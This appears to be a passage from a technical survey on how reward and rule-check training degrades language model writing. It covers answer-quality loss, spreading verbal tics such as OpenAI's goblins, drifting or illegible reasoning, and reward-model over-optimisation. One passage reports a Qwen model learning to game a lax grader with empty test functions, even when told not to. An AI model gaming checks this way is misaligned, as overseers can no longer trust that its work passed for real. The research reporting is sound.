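$$Q_0(x) - Q_1(x,c) = \underbrace{Q_0(x) - Q_0(x,c)}_{\text{cost of adding the rule}} + \underbrace{Q_0(x,c) - Q_1(x,c)}_{\text{loss from training}}$$

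The fall from 4.51 to 2.96 measures the second part, because the prompts contained the rules both before and after training. The frontier comparison measures how a rule affects a finished model, which may already have trained on similar rules. We therefore can't tell how much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 7.33-point drop comes from each part without an earlier version of the model.

Even the drop in answer quality from training could come partly from following the rules themselves. Before training, the models satisfied the rules on only 27% of prompts. On the rest, they often ignored the rule and wrote a normal answer, so the rule didn't lower its quality. Once the models comply more often, any harm the rules do to quality affects more of their answers.

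Yoon and colleagues tested for this by separating the prompts by whether the model had passed the check before training. On prompts where it went from failing to passing, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. On prompts where it passed both times, quality still fell by 1.26 points. The model was already following the rule on those prompts before training, so starting to follow it can't explain the second drop.

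In one such case, a user asked what a piece of code does, with the rule that no word appear more than five times. The starting model gave a clear three-sentence explanation, which passed and got a rating of 7. After training, the model's whole answer was the word "config", which also passed but got a rating of 1.

If the 1.26 points are typical of the damage from training, the remaining 0.79 points on newly passing prompts would estimate the drop caused by following the rules. This estimate is rough because the rules that models learn to follow are probably harder than those they already followed, and training may also do more damage on hard rules.

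The mathematics of the KL penalty also suggests that this loss was avoidable. With a pass-or-fail reward, as with the capped letter count, the best policy gives passing responses in the same proportions as the reference model. Its passing answers should be about as good, on average, as the reference model's passing answers to the same prompt. The fall of 1.26 points suggests that training didn't reach that policy. Training seems instead to have taught the models habits, such as brevity, that help with many rules at once. The argument applies only loosely here, because the models weren't trained on IFBench's rules.

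### Rules that the answer already follows

Adding a rule can do harm even when a correct answer already follows it. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved and extracted five rules from each successful answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer had used a system of equations, for example, a rule might require a system of equations. They then gave the model each task again with its five rules attached. The old answer would still have been correct, so following the rules did not require a worse answer. In a manual check, 195 of 200 rules matched the answers they came from.

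The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each model still solved.

| Model | Mathematics | Questions needing several facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |

These figures overstate the effect of the rules. Qi and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had solved, and some of those successes must have been lucky, so almost any change to the prompt would lower the score. To check this in mathematics, they reworded each task to be as long as the version with rules. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the reworded tasks, compared with 89.4% with the rules. So about half of the loss in mathematics came from changing the prompt at all, and the rules added about five percentage points. The researchers made no such comparison for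 programming, where the losses were much larger.

Telling the model to put the correct solution first didn't reliably help. High compliance didn't mean the task had gone well, either. When mathematical answers had to include between 1 and 16 keywords, models satisfied more than 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the tasks.

The experiment measures correct solutions, not readability. But it does mean that adding a rule can make a model's answers worse than following the rule requires. Part of the measured decline comes from the model handling a harmless rule badly, and a better model could avoid that part.

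### Format restrictions and reasoning

Researchers have studied this drop in answer quality most closely for formats such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields that programs can read easily. A format rule restricts how an answer looks, but in principle the answer can still contain anything.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses in accuracy when models of the time had to answer in a strict format. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of school mathematics problems in plain text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and 49.3% when it had to fill in specified JSON fields. On some classification tasks the restricted format helped, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. In one puzzle, the order of the fields caused the loss, rather than the punctuation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason"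 field and so committed to an answer before reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt disputes the result because the study used different prompts for the two conditions, and one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or said which fields to use. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better in a structured format on all three reasoning tasks, including 77% against 73% on a puzzle about the last letters of names. Kurt has a commercial interest, since his company, .txt, develops tools for producing structured output, and the differences are small for a test of 150 questions. But his criticism of the prompts is sound, so the 2024 figures shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much JSON lowers performance.

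Later studies controlled the comparison better. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by blocking invalid tokens. In six models with downloadable weights, asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, and some of their scores rose.

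Lee and colleagues also asked for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and had a model judge rate them out of 100. Qwen3-8B's rating fell 13.7 points from 51.5. To check whether the judge simply disliked the markup, they removed it and asked for a new rating. The fall was still 10.1 points, so most of the decline was in the prose. When the model wrote its text first and converted it to LaTeX afterwards, the loss shrank to 6.1 points, or 2.5 with the markup removed. For Qwen3-32B, writing first cut the loss from 6.8 points to 0.5. The models could therefore write good prose in the required format, but they failed to do so in one step.

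Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on the model's spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% of a set of hard mathematics problems with or without a long JSON template. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the template. Haiku scored 80.7% with an equally detailed prompt that allowed ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

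Haiku's score fell largely because the model ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, lost 28 points even with four times the token limit, so the template itself seems to have interfered with its reasoning. The token limit and the long template may also explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same Haiku model. Even strong models may lose a little on problems near the limit of their ability. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, though that is only seven questions out of 133.

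Fan also cites a 2026 causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Together, the studies suggest that format rules reduce capable models' performance only slightly on most tasks but can reduce weaker models' performance a lot. The models in Yoon and colleagues' five settings have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so rules may well have made their answers worse even before any training on rules began. Any such effect would already be reflected in the starting quality of 4.51, so it can't explain the further fall to 2.96.

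### Length and the judge's preferences

A model judge gave all these quality ratings, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges tend to rate long answers higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was also instructed to consider depth and "sufficient detail". Rule training shortened the answers, so a bias towards length could explain some of the fall in ratings.

Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues counts against length as the main explanation. They trained the small Qwen model with an extra reward for probable text, and its answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens, more than three times their original length. These answers were full of repetition and had an average rating of 1.91, lower than the 2.16 for the short answers. The judge evidently didn't reward length without content. The flower-shop response is useless, though it would also be long if it met its 972-word minimum.

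The short answers also lack things that any reader would want. Someone who asks what a function does learns nothing from "config", and a list of four musical terms doesn't define them. Other short answers may be adequate, and a judge that favors detail would mark them down unfairly. Yoon and colleagues didn't compare answers of equal length or collect human ratings, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the evidence that the answers got worse is much stronger.

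A second bias could arise because the judge rates each response as an answer to the request alone. If it isn't shown the rule, it may penalise an emoji after every sentence or a strange choice of words that the rule required. This would exaggerate the effect of adding a rule, and could explain part of the decline in the frontier comparison. It matters less for the prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training, because both answers followed the same rule and should both look odd to the judge. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on those prompts.

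### Contrived rules

IFBench includes rules that few people need, such as making the length of every word a prime number, including at least ten palindromes, or using no spaces. Pyatkin and colleagues admit that their rules may sometimes seem "unnatural or contrived", because they used only rules that a program can check. They inspected samples to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the rule.

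A few rules go further and require the model not to answer. One IFBench rule is to output only the sentence that states the rule and ignore all other requests. A model that obeys it perfectly should get full marks for compliance but will get a very low rating for quality. Some training rules also require the model to copy the request without answering it. Those examples reward the model for ignoring the user's question, and the habit could spread to prompts where the user wants an answer.

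The fall in quality depended on the reward as well as on the rules. When Yoon and colleagues trained on the same prompts and rules with a modified reward, average quality stayed at 4.59 and compliance still rose, but only to 34.64.

The damage also appears in tests with more natural requirements. Yoon and colleagues used three benchmarks that test qualities such as meaning and usefulness as well as format, one of them with criteria written by experts. Across five models and nine measures, training on rule checks improved the score in only 14 of 45 cases. On a measure of whether answers were useful and factual, Tülu's score fell from 58.9 to 50.0. The larger Qwen model in thinking mode barely changed on that measure, going from 63.3 to 62.6, and the share of its responses that met all the experts' criteria rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. Reasoning first may make it easier for a model to follow a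 rule and still answer well, but two model sizes are too few to be sure.

Training on rules doesn't always make answers worse. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) took 25,000 existing requests with good answers and had a language model work out rules that the answers already followed, which produces fewer unrealistic combinations of rules. A reasoning model checked the rules about content or style, which made up about 78% of the total, and programs checked the rest. Training an early version of Tülu 3 this way raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. A second model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

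The early Tülu model had not yet had preference training, so it had more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used. The two papers also report different AlpacaEval 2 scores for the early model, 7.9 and 12.4, so only the direction of change is comparable. Peng and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on their own data, in which programs checked the hard rules and nothing checked the rest. The IFEval score still rose, to 74.7, but the score on CFBench, which tests a wide range of rules, fell from 63 to 59. When the rest was checked too, the CFBench score rose to 72. Using more natural rules was therefore not enough to prevent a decline in what the programs didn't check.

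## How the effect spreads beyond the rewarded text

After Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model to follow checkable rules, a judge also rated its answers to ordinary requests without such rules lower, though the reward had never scored those answers. Training in one setting can change a model's writing in others because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt and developers often reuse its outputs as training data.

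### One set of parameters for every prompt

If a model stored its answer to each prompt in a separate row of a table, training on one prompt would leave the other rows as they were. A language model instead computes every answer from the same parameters, so an update for one prompt can change its answers to all of them. Take the basic update rule, with η for the size of the step. Training on a response y to a prompt x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ by approximately

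$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\;\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that make one response more probable also tend to make the other more probable. It is zero if the two responses depend on separate parameters, as they would in the table.

Suppose a model uses the word "goblin" in 1% of its playful answers and 0.01% of its other answers, and the log-odds of using the word are the sum of a number common to all prompts and a number specific to the kind of prompt. If training on playful answers raises the common number by ln 3, the rates roughly triple to 3% and 0.03%, even though training rewarded the word only in playful answers. If training raised only the number for playful prompts, the rate in other answers would stay at 0.01%.

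### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare.

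The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions were to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

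The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI also suspected the training, which had rewarded a Nerdy style. Staff compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited, though OpenAI doesn't report how much higher. The comparison also can't fully separate the words from the style around them, since an answer that mentions a goblin may score well for its jokes. Training would make the word "goblin" more probable in either case.

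The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. We would expect this from the invented example if training changes something that all prompts share. Because the two settings started from very different rates, the similar proportional rise also explains how the habit could spread while most mentions of goblins stayed in Nerdy responses.

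The habit could also spread through training data. Once the reward had made mentions of goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates them mentions goblins more often, and its outputs may become examples too. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

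*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows on a small scale how a model can pick up a mannerism from another model's outputs. One model was trained on outputs from another that had a habit of writing haiku. When asked about the most beautiful thing it could imagine, the trained model answered with three short lines about mist, blooms and flowers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although the Nerdy personality was never available in it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI therefore gave its coding tool Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other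 creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction can hide the habit without changing the parameters that produce it.

The case is good evidence that a verbal habit can spread beyond the setting where a developer rewards it, but not that coherence can collapse in the same way, because a metaphor about a goblin is still grammatical and easy to understand. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and even charming. The explanation rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own models. The company doesn't report a second training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested the cause more directly, or say how much of the spread came from reused outputs.

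### Controlled tests of the spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such habits spread in two small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers that mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) before every example. They then counted mentions of goblins in the models' answers under that prompt and under others. For the results in the table, the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

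| Model | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with a KL term | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a KL term | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The KL term penalised changes to the answers the model gave without a special system prompt. That was enough to keep most goblins out of its answers under other prompts too.

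Other training prompts confined the habit without any penalty. After a model was trained under a prompt called Playful Mentor, its goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues compared 15 training prompts and four habits, measuring how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state under the default prompt. The farther the prompt moved them, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

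Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. When a prompt leaves this character mostly unchanged, as "You are a helpful assistant" does, training under it alters the default and so affects answers under other prompts. Training under a more distinctive prompt mainly changes how the model responds to that prompt. Playful Mentor's narrow effect need not conflict with OpenAI's account, even though Playful Mentor sounds a lot like Nerdy. Most of OpenAI's goblins also appeared in Nerdy responses, and if the rate elsewhere started out tiny, even a large relative rise would hardly reduce a gap of 62 points.

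Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained it under other prompts to be sycophantic, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong solution. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin training. The gap between its rate under the training prompt and its average rate elsewhere fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Developers usually train models in several stages, so testing one stage on its own may underestimate how far a habit will spread.

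Those experiments taught the habit through examples, but in OpenAI's account it began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote, even one that tested nothing. The model came to exploit this in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to another prompt without weakening, at least when the training prompt is a fairly ordinary one about being a programmer.

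### Mixed languages in unrewarded reasoning

A reward can also affect parts of a response that it doesn't score. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward based only on the answer. If the answer is correct, training also makes the preceding reasoning more probable, even if it is badly written.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning in between. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in their assigned parts of the response. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The pretrained model had learned from text in several languages,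 mainly those two, and the reward didn't depend on keeping to one. Training included a small KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty couldn't keep the text close to its original style for long.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward:

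$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek tested a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the prompt's language. Reasoning with 150 English words out of 200 would score 0.75 on an English prompt. In a model with 7 billion parameters, consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward is only a proxy for readability, since 200 unconnected English words would get full marks.

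Later studies found the same drift in other languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning continues, a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its pretraining. In an experiment in *Think Natively* (2025), removing a language-consistency reward raised accuracy but led the model to answer every question in English. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on mathematics problems in eight languages. The model kept to English and Russian at every level of difficulty, but its reasoning in the other languages became much less consistent as the problems got harder.

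English reasoning may be coherent even if it is no use to someone who reads only Swahili. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so mixed text doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning has broken down.

### Evidence of unreadable reasoning

Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and reported that three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, often wrote random words and nonsensical phrases before giving perfectly coherent answers.

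For DeepSeek-R1, the result mostly disappeared in a later test. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist gave the model the same 100 science questions through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score, graded by GPT-4o, fell from 4.31 to 2.28. The share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The first host had probably run the model incorrectly, and Jose accepted that this had contaminated the original results. The new test covered only DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't settle how readable the other models' reasoning was.

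A comment on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes a strange passage from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word for no obvious reason, and suspects that o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a few striking quotations how common such text is.

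Studies differ on what counts as readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some ask people whether they can follow the text, while others use a model judge. Text with clear sentences can still be hard to follow, because it may skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

### What training on answers alone allows

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the problem mathematically. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the policy, taken over the reasoning and the answer together:

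$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)$$

Researchers have proved that when a model is trained on answers alone, its reasoning can drift from human writing without limit while the reward never falls. Drift here is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Suppose people write a solution in plain English 99% of the time and in an obscure shorthand 1% of the time, and a model is equally accurate in both. If the model uses plain English half the time, its drift is about 0.64 nats. The drift rises to 13.6 nats if it uses plain English once in a million tries, and to 20.5 nats if it does so once in a billion. The reward is the same in all three cases because the model's accuracy doesn't change.

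Supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can drift, because the loss rises if the model makes the example solutions too improbable. But the limit depends on the examples, and a model trained on strange text may still drift far.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may not be able to keep reasoning readable without reducing performance. But the theorem doesn't establish that, because their measure of drift includes the answers. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so a model that never does has infinite drift by this measure, even if it reasons exactly as people do when they get the problem right. They recognise that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong and still answered correctly,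 its words must have changed meaning. Their reply doesn't cover a model that writes correct reasoning in ordinary English.

Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning on the answers or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure readability, they cut off each model's reasoning at ten points and had three other models guess its answer from the partial reasoning, without the question. A negative number in the last column of the table means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

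| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with about the same accuracy. They think the text drifts when a model has to learn something new. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question.

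The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and gives a new customer 30% off. The trained Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", but still got the correct price of $70. In another solution, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and again got the correct final answer. A reader can follow both solutions, though neither is well written.

Fine-tuning on clear worked solutions may have made those models' reasoning easier to follow, so the gap doesn't prove that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to follow. The comparison also covers only three models, so Qwen may have differed for reasons other than its head start.

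### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

A model can drift little even when its reward doesn't penalize drift. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

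Lambert describes a similar contrast in *Lecture 10* using a navigation task. The models trained with compass directions but were tested with left and right. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on responses it has just written. Suppose a model solves a problem in plain English 30% of the time, solves it in garbled text 1% of the time, and gets it wrong 69% of the time. Removing the wrong answers and keeping the rest in proportion gives a model that is always right and writes plain English 97% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2 nats, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Fine-tuning on the garbled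 solutions would also make the model always right, but the divergence would be 4.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-right model closest to the original.

"RL's Razor" tested the explanation on a small network that learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so the network could succeed in many ways. It had earlier learned to recognise clothes, and its KL divergence from the original model on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much of that earlier skill it lost. In the language models, the figure was 71%. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from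 staying close to the original model, which on-policy training tends to do without being told to.

That protection is weaker on hard problems. By the same calculation, Qwen, which solved 61% of its problems in Sullivan and Koller's experiment, would have to move at least 0.5 nats to solve them all. For Gemma, which solved 3%, the minimum is 3.5 nats. When correct answers are rare, training also has few examples to reinforce, so a strange style in some of them could strongly affect how the model writes.

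The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* also measure little about prose, since they are mainly multiple-choice questions, programming problems and checkable rules. Scores on such tests can stay steady while the writing gets worse, as GSM8K and MMLU scores did after rule training. The tests would probably also miss a habit of mentioning goblins, or the loss of variety in the model whose stories all ended at a wedding party.

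## The same pattern with reward models learned from preferences

A letter counter or a rule checker doesn't measure how well an answer is written. Developers who want helpful, well-written answers therefore often train against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Its score reflects much more of what people want. But if training pushes the score high enough, the answers still get worse, and in one early experiment they became full of misspelled stock phrases.

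### How people's choices become a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a component that outputs a single number, r, for a response y to a prompt x. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two summaries score 2 and 1, it predicts that a person would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices people made. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the summary that scored 2 and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

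Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries from a small model, their larger reward model matched a rater's choice 70.8% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other (68.6%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, a change that counting words can't detect, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

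The reward model's score is still a narrow proxy, partly because the raters' choices don't include their reasons, so the model can learn to reward length itself. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with summaries that people had improved by shortening them. Human raters chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The comparisons also cover a small range of texts. The raters saw summaries written by people and by the models of the time, but not the unusual text a policy might write after thousands of updates, so the reward model's score for such text is an extrapolation.

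### The over-optimised summaries of 2020

Moderate training on the score worked well. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

To see how far this could go, the researchers trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model with a range of KL penalties. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher reward-model scores were associated with lower human preference.

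The researchers published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the original model. For a summary of 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times more probable than under the original model. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to swearing and a plea for help. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the samples contain "negatively effecting" and some misspelling of "thoughtwise", and many end in "pls halp".

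Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. Optimising the learned reward therefore preserved some meaning, whereas optimising a letter count would lead to a string of e's that conveys nothing. Like the wedding parties in the over-optimised story model, the stock phrases appear whatever the prompt.

One of the researchers' tests suggests that the pleas came from a bias in the reward model. They added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher than the original about 66% of the time. The policy in the samples had trained against a different reward model of that size, which may have had the same bias.

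The researchers also optimised ROUGE, the word-overlap score that Paulus and colleagues had used. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The larger reward model still matched 62% of choices on those summaries. Raters also agreed with each other less often on them, so part of the drop is probably because the summaries were harder to tell apart.

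### Best-of-n sampling

In the ROUGE comparison, the researchers optimised using *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't train a policy. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

This procedure defines a new distribution over responses, and its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. With a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the best of n draws, a response at position u becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times more probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

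$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log n + (n-1)\log u\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over the responses that best-of-n selects. Choosing the best of 4 responses gives 0.64 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. For the model that answers "Yes" or "Sure" with equal probability, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, so best-of-1,000 can't reach the 5.9 nats that the formula gives. The same limit applies to a pass-or-fail check that half of all responses pass. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the n draws, which is usually true of long answers with finely graded scores.

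Best-of-n can only return text that the reference model wrote, which helps keep the output grammatical, much as choosing among 20 captions did for Lazaridou and colleagues. It also takes a lot of compute, because each further nat of divergence from the reference model requires about 2.7 times as many responses.

### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of hundreds of runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its score as true quality, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

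This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

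The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues found that it followed two simple curves, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the measurements separately for each method and proxy. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, which they set to zero in these runs because using it had widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

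Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\Big), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\Big)$$

In an invented example, α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.2 for both.

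| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

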